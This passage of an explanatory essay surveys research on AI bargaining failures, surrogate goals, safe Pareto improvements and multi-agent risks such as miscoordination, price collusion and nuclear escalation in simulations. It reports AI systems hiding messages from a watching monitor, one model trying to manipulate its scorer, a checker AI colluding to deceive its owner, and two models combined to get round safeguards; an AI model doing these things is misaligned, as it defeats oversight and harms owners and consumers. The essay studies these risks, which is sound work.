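On a scale where 0 is a failure to cooperate and 1 is the best result by either rule, two utilitarian agents from separate runs scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player followed which rule. This is probably because cooperation breaks down only when the disadvantaged player's rule calls for compensation and the other player's rule doesn't.

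The researchers then made some agents flexible. Before punishing its partner, a flexible agent checks whether the partner is following another acceptable rule. If so, the agent picks a rule at random again. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.69 when the inequality-averse agent was flexible and to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent was.

However, a flexible agent can be exploited. If it accepts either rule, it will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on, so developers have a reason to build stubborn agents. Two stubborn agents that insist on different rules must lose something, even with perfect communication. In the lopsided game, if the first agent insists on Bach and the second on Stravinsky, the first cannot average more than 2 a round. If it could, going along with Stravinsky would never have been an equilibrium choice for it. By the same reasoning,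 the second cannot average more than 1. This argument assumes that agents play equilibria, an assumption that a 2026 post listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page criticises as confused. The post recommends reasoning from what agents might believe about each other instead.

The experiment is good evidence that success in the prisoner's dilemma, or with a training partner, doesn't show that an agent can bargain with strangers. It is much weaker evidence of how often advanced systems would fail. The agents were small, couldn't discuss the problem, and knew each other's rewards exactly. Once separate runs had settled on different concerts, failure was almost inevitable, and Clifton himself called the LOLA result unsurprising.

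In Bach or Stravinsky, the researchers also discarded agents that were trained on the utilitarian rule but had learned the egalitarian outcome, which made the two groups differ more than training alone had. In the coin game, LOLA nearly always produced roughly egalitarian agents, so agents from different runs had little to disagree about. Training may therefore sometimes produce a common convention without anyone planning it, and language models trained on much of the same text might share more conventions than these agents did.

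### Threats against something harmless

If some bargaining will fail whatever developers do, it would help to make failure less harmful. One proposal is for an AI that expects threats to adopt a "surrogate goal", an additional goal that its owner doesn't care about. Caspar Oesterheld had the idea in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Tobias Baumann published it under that name in 2017, according to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In Clifton's example, the goal is that nobody presses a certain harmless button. An extortionist can then threaten to press the button, and if the AI refuses to pay, the worst that happens is that somebody presses it.

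An example with invented numbers shows why an extortionist might go along with this. He demands 10 from the AI.

| | Threat to the owner's property | Threat to press the button |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the AI pays** | 70% | 70% |
| **Cost to the extortionist of carrying out the threat** | 5 | 4 |
| **Cost to the owner if he does** | 100 | 0 |
| **Extortionist's average result** | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8 |
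| **Owner's average result** | −0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −37 | −0.7 × 10 = −7 |

Both the extortionist and the AI do better when the threat is against the button. But the AI has to take threats to the button as seriously as threats to the property. If it paid only 60% of the time to protect the button, the extortionist would average 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4 and would go back to threatening the property. If it paid more than 70% of the time, the extortionist would gain, and others might copy him. A surrogate goal only makes extortion less destructive; it doesn't stop extortion or make the target more resistant to it.

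*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models. One method uses scaffolding, the software and prompts around a model, to translate a threat against the surrogate into an equivalent threat against something the owner cares about, so that the model can respond as it normally would. In one version, the researchers first train the model further to improve its translation. They stress that the change must not harm the model's behaviour in other situations, for instance by making it avoid ordinary tasks because they involve buttons.

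### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, turned the idea into a general theory. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that is guaranteed to leave none of them worse off than their default way of bargaining would. In symbols, Γ is the original game, Γˢ is the new one, Π(Γ) is the outcome when the parties' representatives play Γ, and u gives the payoffs to the parties themselves. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

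u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every party, with certainty

This differs from an ordinary deal because it holds "with certainty", so the parties do not have to estimate or agree on how their representatives would have played the original game.

Their main example concerns two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each appoints a commission of experts, which can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. A country with an army gets a payoff of 5 against a country without one, which gets −5, so by default both countries arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

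Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both countries forbid their commissions from raising an army and tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as the war. Each pair of numbers below gives Aliceland's payoff, then Bobbesia's.

| | What the countries get if both arm | What the unarmed commissions must pretend the result is worth | What the countries actually get if neither arms |
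|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

For the commissions, the new game differs from the old one only in its labels, so they should play it the same way. If they would both have demanded the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. If Aliceland would have demanded it and Bobbesia would have yielded, nothing changes.

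In the game's one symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4. War then breaks out one time in sixteen, and each country's average payoff is 0.75. Under the new instructions, the commissions clash just as often, but the clashes are harmless, so the average payoff rises to 1.

Simply agreeing to share the desert would also give each country 1. But Aliceland would refuse if it expected Bobbesia to yield, because it would then be giving up a payoff of 2. It has no such reason to refuse the safe Pareto improvement, which still gives it 2 if Bobbesia yields and protects it if Bobbesia doesn't.

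In a related proposal, DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems could make the same demands as before and, if these clash, honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting. The two systems that each gave themselves a 70% chance of winning the mineral deposit would each expect 70 from the simulation, compared with 55 from a real war. They don't have to agree on who is right, but they must trust the same simulation, which may require them to reveal the military secrets that kept them from settling. DiGiovanni counts single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent.

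### What they require

Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the Demand Game, works only if the two countries' instructions are binding, conditional on each other, and visible to both sides. Otherwise one country could secretly arm and get a payoff of 5. AI systems would similarly need to inspect each other's code or instructions and confirm that these are the ones in use. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that this transparency can also make conflict worse, because an aggressive commitment is more attractive when the other side can verify it.

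The commissions must also play the new game the same way as the old one. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive this from two assumptions. The first is that removing options that are always worse than some other option does not change how the commissions play. The second is that the commissions play two games alike if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of the payoffs.

Both assumptions are reasonable for a program that receives only a table of payoffs, but they are less secure for a system that understands what the labels mean. The improvement depends on the commissions sincerely treating a harmless event as a disaster. A commission that knew a clash of unarmed leaders was harmless would always demand the desert, because demanding would bring its country 1 instead of 0 if the other side did too, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side didn't.

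Because the people who choose the representatives know that a clash will be harmless, they might also be tempted to appoint tougher negotiators than they otherwise would, much as insured drivers may take less care. Their counterparts would expect this and might refuse to take part. DiGiovanni considers two possible safeguards. One requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme. The other requires the agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the counterpart would not join.

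The second safeguard is stricter. Suppose an AI demands 60% from everybody but would have demanded 50% if it had known that nobody would join. It satisfies the first safeguard, because its demand doesn't depend on who joins, but it breaks the second, because it chose a higher demand in the hope that clashes would do little harm. DiGiovanni and his colleagues don't yet know whether the stricter safeguard is necessary. If it is, the order of decisions matters a lot. An AI that already has its surrogate goal will set its demands carefully because it has something to lose, but if its developers fix the demands first and add the surrogate goal afterwards, they can set reckless demands and risk little.

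Parties may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to adopt, since one improvement may favour Aliceland and another Bobbesia. This would bring back the bargaining problem that the method was supposed to avoid. A party might also refuse every improvement to look aggressive.

Oesterheld has also pointed out that the proof compares the new instructions only with the default, in which each country tells its commission to play the original game as well as it can. A country might still prefer some other instruction. For example, if Aliceland expected Bobbesia to give in, it might prefer to order its commission to demand the desert with an army whatever happens. A safe Pareto improvement is therefore safe only relative to the default, and a party also needs a reason to care about the default more than the other alternatives.

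### Later versions

Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé addressed some of these problems in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). In their version, the parties do have beliefs about how bargaining will go, and they submit programs that can read each other's code. A program makes its usual demand, and if the demands clash, it proposes a less harmful way for the negotiation to fail. If the other program makes the same proposal, both accept it.

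DiGiovanni illustrates this with two agents bargaining over the values of a powerful successor AI. One insists on a 50% share for its own values, while the other insists on 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when these clash, each attempts a takeover without any doomsday device. This outcome is still bad, but it is less bad for both of them than the doomsday device being triggered.

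The 2024 paper also gives conditions under which each agent would choose to use such a program and end up no worse off than if it had given in completely. When demands clash, each agent offers its rival a fallback that is no better for the rival than giving in would have been, so the rival has nothing to gain from causing a clash. In the Demand Game, a country that gives in gets 0, so this would raise the payoff from a clash from −3 to 0 rather than to 1. The result depends on assumptions about what agents believe, including that they don't expect those who refuse to take part to bargain harder against those who do.

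Another line of work reduces the need to inspect instructions in advance. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can check afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider, such as someone designing a market's rules, who chooses which game others will play. The outsider can sometimes tell that one game will turn out better than another without predicting how anyone will play either.

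Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the parties pay each other. In their example, a game of Chicken, the second player has a third option, to concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never concede without being paid, because swerving always gives it more. But the total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, so the players can agree that the second will concede and that they will divide the 8 between them.

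In a token game, each player writes down "dare" or "swerve", and binding commitments turn those choices into a real outcome. For example, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3.

| | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only the first dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
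| **Only the second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic problem as before but never do worse and usually do better. To keep the games equivalent, daring must still be dangerous. If both players write "dare", they carry out a lottery in which they really crash five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2. The method therefore doesn't eliminate conflict, because the players must be willing to crash on purpose.

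Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that these extensions, especially payments, made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common and more valuable in randomly generated games. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the token game's outcome, a safe Pareto improvement exists in nearly every game where the total to be shared isn't fixed. However, real disputes may have a different structure from random games, and parties who can already make reliable payments and enforce contracts have solved much of the problem.

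Finding an improvement can also be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete under their original assumptions, so no known method is fast for every large game. The problem becomes much easier if the parties can invent new options for their representatives and freely choose which feasible result each option leads to, as in a token game.

### Could promoting them backfire?

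The Center wants AI companies to avoid actions that would prevent later systems from using safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni's example is a developer that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible protection against misalignment, but it would also stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach any humans. He suggests an exception for such cases. Developers would have to word the exception carefully, since a misaligned AI could describe any change it wanted as a surrogate goal.

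The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* warns that interventions to promote safe Pareto improvements "might actually undermine" them. The conditions above suggest how. If an AI is known to favour milder outcomes when bargaining fails, others may demand more. If it offers a fallback unconditionally, a rival loses little by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni acknowledges that one of the algorithms in the 2024 paper has this flaw. Training a model to handle these situations could also change how it bargains in other situations.

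Outsiders at a February 2026 workshop told the Center on Long-Term Risk that it needed clearer concepts and tests for plainly bad behaviour (*Summer Update 2026*). The Center's new agenda therefore begins with tests for unambiguous mistakes, such as a model recommending an irreversible commitment without considering any alternative. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given plenty of background material.

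A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda asked for a list of scenarios in which safe Pareto improvements should help if the research succeeds. The request is fair because the published examples involve imaginary deserts, buttons and doomsday devices, and a company can't easily judge a proposal without knowing which real negotiations it would change.

### Would smarter systems cooperate anyway?

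The most natural objection to this work is that capable AI systems will do it better than people can. A superintelligent AI would have strong reasons to avoid a wasteful war and would understand game theory far better than we do. Kosoy made a version of this objection in reply to Critch.

Clifton agreed that the ability to cooperate is often useful and that people with aligned superhuman assistants would be better placed to work on cooperation. But he gave several reasons not to wait. Alignment may fail early, so that nobody ever has such assistants. Developers may go straight to very powerful systems without first building a series of helpful weaker ones. Events may move too fast for anyone to stop and solve the problem. Even if the first powerful systems are aligned, they will have to bargain over the design of their successors, using whatever bargaining habits their developers gave them.

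DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, because an early system or its owners might make a crude commitment that rules these improvements out. He thinks even a modest increase in the probability is worth pursuing, given how much a war between such systems could destroy.

The reply about early commitments is the most convincing. A later system can repeat any research people do today, probably faster, but it can't reverse a binding commitment that its predecessor made before understanding the consequences. The reply about early misalignment is weaker because, as Clifton recognised, a misaligned system may not want to use these methods. The replies therefore support keeping developers and early systems from binding themselves too soon more strongly than they support working out every later bargain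 in detail.

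## The Cooperative AI Foundation's catalogue of multi-agent failures, and tests on present systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues ways that interactions between AI agents can go wrong. Agents with different interests can fail to reach a bargain, agents with exactly the same goal can get in each other's way, and agents that bargain very well can do so at somebody else's expense. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate, published the catalogue in February. Its 44 authors include Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who developed much of the theory of bargaining failure, and Jan Kulveit, a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment".

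The Cooperative AI Foundation's catalogue omits any risk that could arise in much the same way with a single AI system, so it doesn't cover the ordinary problem of alignment. It is therefore close to a list of the ways a world of aligned systems could still go wrong. According to the catalogue, even capable, aligned agents with very similar goals can produce disastrous outcomes.

### Three kinds of failure

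Hammond and colleagues classify failures by how far the agents' goals agree and whether people wanted the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | What people want | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | The same | Cooperation | Two self-driving cars block an ambulance because they pull over to different sides |
| **Conflict** | Partly shared, partly opposed | Cooperation | Several fishing fleets empty a lake |
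| **Collusion** | The same, or partly shared | Competition | Two shops' pricing agents keep prices high |

Miscoordination requires the agents to have identical preferences about the outcome. People rarely do, since even teammates may disagree about who should score the winning point. But it is easy to give several machines exactly the same goal, so miscoordination is most likely when one owner assigns a group of agents to one task.

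The catalogue uses "conflict" much more broadly than everyday speech does. In a mixed-motive interaction, the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. Any outcome of such an interaction counts as conflict if a Pareto improvement was possible, meaning that some party could have done better without another doing worse. An overfished lake counts, as does a lawsuit that costs both sides more than a settlement would. The two friends who end up at separate concerts are also in conflict by this definition, because they prefer different composers.

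Collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It doesn't require a secret agreement, since two pricing agents may each learn separately that cutting prices is unprofitable.

All three failures can happen when every agent is aligned with its principal. The ambulance might be stuck behind two cars that are both trying to let it through, and pricing agents that keep prices high are doing what the shops' owners want. Some collusion depends on misalignment, though. For example, an AI that is supposed to check another AI's work might help it deceive their owner.

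Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because agents' goals can conflict with what people want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively.

### Seven risk factors

The catalogue also describes seven overlapping risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to these failures. The authors don't claim the list is complete.

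In an information asymmetry, one agent knows something important that another doesn't. The owner of a good used car may be unable to sell it because buyers can't tell it from a bad one. Agents can also profit by misleading each other. In one experiment, a trading agent rewarded only for profit learned to distort a financial benchmark that other traders relied on.

Commitment and trust are on the list because an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise may also be unable to reverse a mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack disabled its leadership. People would have had little chance to stop it once it was triggered.

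Network effects occur when the connections between agents allow a small change to spread. Gu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single doctored image could pass from agent to agent and compromise a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this takes grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, it would reach a million in twenty steps.

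Destabilising dynamics occur when agents that react to each other enter a runaway loop. In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon offered a biology textbook for $24 million. For example, if one bot always sets its price 25% above its rival's, and the rival always sets its price 1% below the first bot's, each round multiplies the price by about 1.24, so a $30 book passes $24 million after 64 rounds. The American stock market had similar trouble on 6 May 2010, when it lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that fast trading algorithms had made the crash worse but hadn't caused it.

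Selection pressures favour some traits over others, both during training and when users choose which agents to keep. Spite, which Clifton worries about, could be one such trait, since developers might reward agents for beating others rather than for doing well.

Emergent agency means a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. For example, a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. This is the only factor for which Hammond and colleagues give no case study. They knew of no example among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk, but they wrote before hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

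Multi-agent security covers attacks that use several agents or spread between them. Jones and colleagues (2024) combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model whose safeguards they had removed. They gave the capable model the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task and the weaker model the rest. Individual models produced the vulnerable code the researchers wanted less than 3% of the time, while one such combination did so 43% of the time. A human planned the attack, so this was one person using two tools, but it shows that testing each model separately can miss what they can do together.

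The evidence for these factors is very uneven. Economists have studied private information for decades, and there have been real stock market crashes, but the discussion of emergent agency relies mostly on examples of termites and simple robots.

### Drivers with different rules

Hammond and colleagues ran their own experiments where they could find no suitable example. In one, two AI drivers that had not trained together had to clear the way for an ambulance approaching from behind on a two-lane road. Both drivers were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers had trained one further on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Another model, GPT-4 Vision, described each simulated scene in words, and each driver then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. A run failed if the drivers'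 moves blocked the ambulance.

The two specially trained drivers failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while ordinary GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40 (5%). This difference is far too large to be chance, but the researchers had trained the two drivers on conflicting rules that, if followed perfectly, would have made them pull over to opposite sides every time. The result is therefore better evidence of how faithfully the models followed their training than of how often real cars would clash. A car maker would train its cars on the rules of the country where it sells them.

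The drivers also couldn't talk to each other. A message as short as "I'm going right" would have solved the problem, because neither driver had any reason to lie. Miscoordination between capable systems is more likely when there is no time to talk, or when the agents don't know that their habits differ. The agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiments, for example, learned incompatible habits that no one had written into their rules.

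### News passed along a chain

Another experiment tested what happens to facts when AI systems keep rewriting each other's work. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or in a humorous tone. After every rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the original questions from the new version, and GPT-4 marked its answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

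If the loss was spread evenly across the rewrites, each one removed about 6% of the remaining correct answers. An editor who compared each version only with the one before it might find that tolerable, but over eight rewrites more than a third of the correct answers were lost.

The experiment's title refers to "falsities and bias", but its measure doesn't distinguish a false fact from a missing one, and a short, funny version of a story is supposed to leave things out. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with human editors, who would lose facts too. A better model than GPT-3.5 would probably lose fewer. If a model lost only 1% of the information per rewrite, 92% of the original would survive eight rewrites, but only 37% would survive a hundred. Better models therefore make long chains safer, but someone would still need to check the final version against the original.

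In a third experiment, a small language model sometimes tried to manipulate another model that was scoring its work.

### Sharing a lake

The most widely used test of conflict between language-model agents is GovSim, a game that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Several agents share a resource that renews itself, such as fish in a lake. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version in which the lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Each round, every agent privately decides how many to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to 100, and the lake collapses if fewer than 5 are left. The game lasts at most 12 rounds.

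With five agents, the largest sustainable catch is 10 fish each, because the 50 left over grow back to 100. If the agents keep catching even slightly more than that, the fish eventually run out.

| Catch per agent each round | What happens to the lake | Total catch of all five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Survives all 12 rounds | 600 |
| 11 | Empty in round 4 | 195 |
| 12 | Empty in round 3 | 160 |
| 20 | Empty in round 1 | 100 |

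Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in scenarios involving fishing, shared pasture and pollution. According to Hammond and colleagues, even the most advanced models had a survival rate of only 54%.

Selfishness is a poor explanation for this failure, because it rarely benefits an agent in this game. Suppose four agents take 10 fish per round and the fifth always takes 11. If nobody reacts, the lake is empty in round 6, and the greedy agent ends up with about 63 fish. It would have had 120 by taking 10 throughout. Taking everything benefits an agent only near the end. For example, an agent that takes 10 per round until round 8, then takes all the fish the others leave, finishes with 130.

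Bad planning therefore explains much of the failure better than conflicting interests do. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the collapses in the original study to the agents' inability to reason about the long-term effects of taking too much. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences managed a shared resource better than short-sighted ones. Such failures should become rarer as models improve.

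The instructions also strongly affect the results. GovSim normally lets the agents negotiate between rounds. Researchers can add a line telling each agent what would happen to the lake if everyone took as much as that agent is about to take, which nearly gives away the answer. *Theory of Scene* removes both aids, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of studies that keep them.

Many teams also consist of copies of one model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, built each team from a single model, such as GPT-4.1 or Llama 3.3, to keep ability constant. This may make cooperation easier, because an agent that knows its partners are copies of itself can reason that they will probably make the same choice it does, so it should choose restraint. It can't rely on this if the other fleets use different models. All the agents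 in the standard game also have equal power, whereas in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* one agent has the right to take everything left in the pool.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version in which five agents make their own rules. After each catch, the agents discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can fine an agent for catching too much, move fish between agents or expel a member. In some of the lakes, fishing alone can't support all five agents.

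In the harshest conditions, the agents often drafted laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down. They were especially willing to propose removing a member, but also especially unwilling to approve it. Unlike in the 2024 failures, the agents apparently understood what would keep the group alive.

However, it isn't clear that the agents behaved badly. A group that refuses to sacrifice one member to save the other four may be following a moral rule that many people share, but a survival score alone would count both that refusal and a stupid mistake as failures. The agents did sometimes sacrifice others or themselves, and expressed ethical concern when they did. The researchers could also steer how willing the agents were to make these sacrifices, so the result depends partly on how people set them up.

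### Do models have stable dispositions?

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether cooperation survives when each new generation of agents can inherit the most successful strategies of the last. The agents played a repeated donation game, in which the recipient of a gift gains more than the giver loses. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each agent has an incentive to keep its money.

Hammond and colleagues report that groups of Claude agents cooperated 80–90% of the time across generations. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini groups often cooperated less than 60% of the time. The published averages cover five runs per model. Since the models had similar abilities, Hammond and colleagues conclude that the models' "dispositions" may also matter.

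If that held across situations, a buyer could use it to choose a cooperative model. Later evidence is mixed. In 2025 Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that produced nearly 32,000 decisions. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores. Gemini had also cooperated little in the donation game. But in Payne's later simulations of nuclear crises, a version of Claude used nuclear weapons most often, although Claude had been the most generous donor in the donation game.

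### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

Each turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. It then publicly announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew this was an accident.

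| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used tactical nuclear weapons** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Went at least as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **Reached all-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each of these percentages is based on only 14 appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself, so they are less precise than they look. The 14% for GPT-5.2 represents two games. In both, the model chose a lesser action, which a simulated accident then escalated to all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

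The models never used the eight options for making concessions. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including a threat, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. This is consistent with a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in some way, even from a neutral start. The two studies' designs differ too much to tell whether newer models are better or worse, but newer models clearly still escalate.

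The most striking change appeared in games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in open-ended games, but in all eight in games with a deadline. Against other models, it won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario.

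Some of his other conclusions have much weaker support. For example, he argues that credible threats can speed up a war, but his evidence is a single game in which two copies of Claude, which found each other highly credible, used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played for all 40 turns.

The instructions probably account for much of the aggression. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini and Claude both repeated this when explaining their moves. In one scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. In others, backing down risked losing further allies. Every game also had a winner, and nobody died in any of them, so a model that escalates in a game like this may simply be trying to win.

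This limits what the study shows about the models' own inclinations, but the results are still relevant. A real defence ministry would also brief its system, and might describe the stakes in much the same way. A system that escalates because its instructions make concessions look unacceptable is at least partly doing what its principal asked, so aligning it with that principal would do little to prevent a war.

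### Sellers that keep prices high

The best real-world evidence of collusion by algorithms comes from systems much simpler than language models. In 2017 many German petrol stations began using software that adjusts prices automatically. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with more than one. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to collude.

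They could do so without exchanging a word. Suppose two sellers can share a profit of 100 per round if both charge a high price. If one of them undercuts the other slightly, it gets the whole 100 once, but the other then cuts its price too and neither earns anything afterwards. Let *d* be the value of a profit next round compared with the same profit now. A seller keeps its price high if

50 + 50*d* + 50*d*² + … = 50 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 100

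which is true when *d* is at least 0.5. With three sellers, each gets only a third of the profit, so *d* must be at least 0.67, and with ten sellers it must be at least 0.9. A high price is therefore easier to keep up when there are few sellers and they are patient.

Older pricing algorithms often needed long training, and competitors could exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether language models, which don't have these drawbacks, would also collude without being asked. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, later tested nine language models and found at least one that kept prices above the competitive level whether there were two sellers or three.

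As with the lake, the instructions can affect the result. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), two GPT-4o agents set prices in six runs of 300 rounds, three with a prompt labelled "collusive" and three with one labelled "competitive". If wording determines whether the same model colludes, a test with one prompt provides little evidence about the model, and a regulator would need to examine the instructions that firms give their agents.

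Laboratory markets may also make collusion look easier than it is. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that earlier studies usually used identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. In the example above, one seller with a *d* of 0.6 is enough to break up a group of three, however patient the other two are. But real markets may come to resemble the laboratory if most shops rent their pricing agents from a handful of AI companies, because many competitors would then be running the same model.

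A remedy for the overfished lake could make this problem worse. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving AI agents cooperative dispositions, and they note that agents that care more about future rewards cooperate better in games like the prisoner's dilemma. The same patience helps sellers keep prices high. Developers can't solve both problems by making agents more cooperative in general, and would need agents that also consider who is harmed by their cooperation.

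Agents can also collude by hiding messages in ordinary text. In a 2024 study by Motwani and colleagues, one model tried to pass a secret to another while a third, equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18% of the time. GPT-2 couldn't do it. The researchers had asked the models to hide messages, so these figures measure their ability to collude, not their tendency to do so.

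### Would more capable systems fail in the same ways?

A failure caused by a lack of skill is poor evidence about much more capable systems. An AI that can plan a long research project can work out how many fish to leave in a lake. The hidden-message study, however, suggests a problem that could worsen in more capable systems, because the ability to hide messages grew with general ability.

Failures that come from incentives are more likely to last. Whether two sellers can keep prices high depends on their patience and earnings, and does not require them to be stupid. Neither does the two laboratories' incentive to rush. Most of the support for this comes from game theory, and the experiments mainly confirm that language models can respond to such incentives.

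More capable agents might escape some of these traps by reading each other's code or paying each other to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues say these methods were still mostly theoretical when they wrote. Researchers had taught small learning agents to reward or influence each other in simple games, but had done little to apply these methods to language-model agents.

The tests also involve few agents. The lake usually has five users, each crisis had two leaders, and Lee and Park's markets had two or three sellers, whereas an economy could contain millions of agents. Some mathematical studies of learning agents suggest that as their number increases, chaotic behaviour becomes normal, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to very different results. Hammond and colleagues hadn't seen such behaviour in leading AI systems, but small experiments would be unlikely to reveal it. Because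 running thousands of the best models together is expensive, Hammond and colleagues suggest training smaller models to stand in for them within a limited task. That would work only if the smaller models made the same mistakes and responded to the same incentives.

Developers could learn more by testing their agents with their competitors' agents before release. But each company has commercial reasons to keep an unreleased system secret, so it may prefer to test alone even if joint tests would benefit them all. Hammond and colleagues suggest governments could help arrange such tests, for example through their AI safety institutes.

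## General intelligence spread over a network of agents: Google DeepMind's proposal

Joint tests would matter even more if the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) were a group of agents. AGI here means a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that one developer will build it as a single system. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind consider the alternative that many agents, each much less general than a human, could together form a "patchwork AGI". They propose to keep such a network safe by having the agents deal with each other in a supervised market.

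A patchwork AGI need not be multipolar, since one company could own all the agents.

### How specialists could add up to a generalist

Tomašev and colleagues use the example of a financial report. Agent A splits up the request. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, and agent D writes and runs code to look for trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

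Agents can differ in this way because of their training, tools or scaffolding. Scaffolding that makes a model good at reading company filings may make it worse at other jobs.

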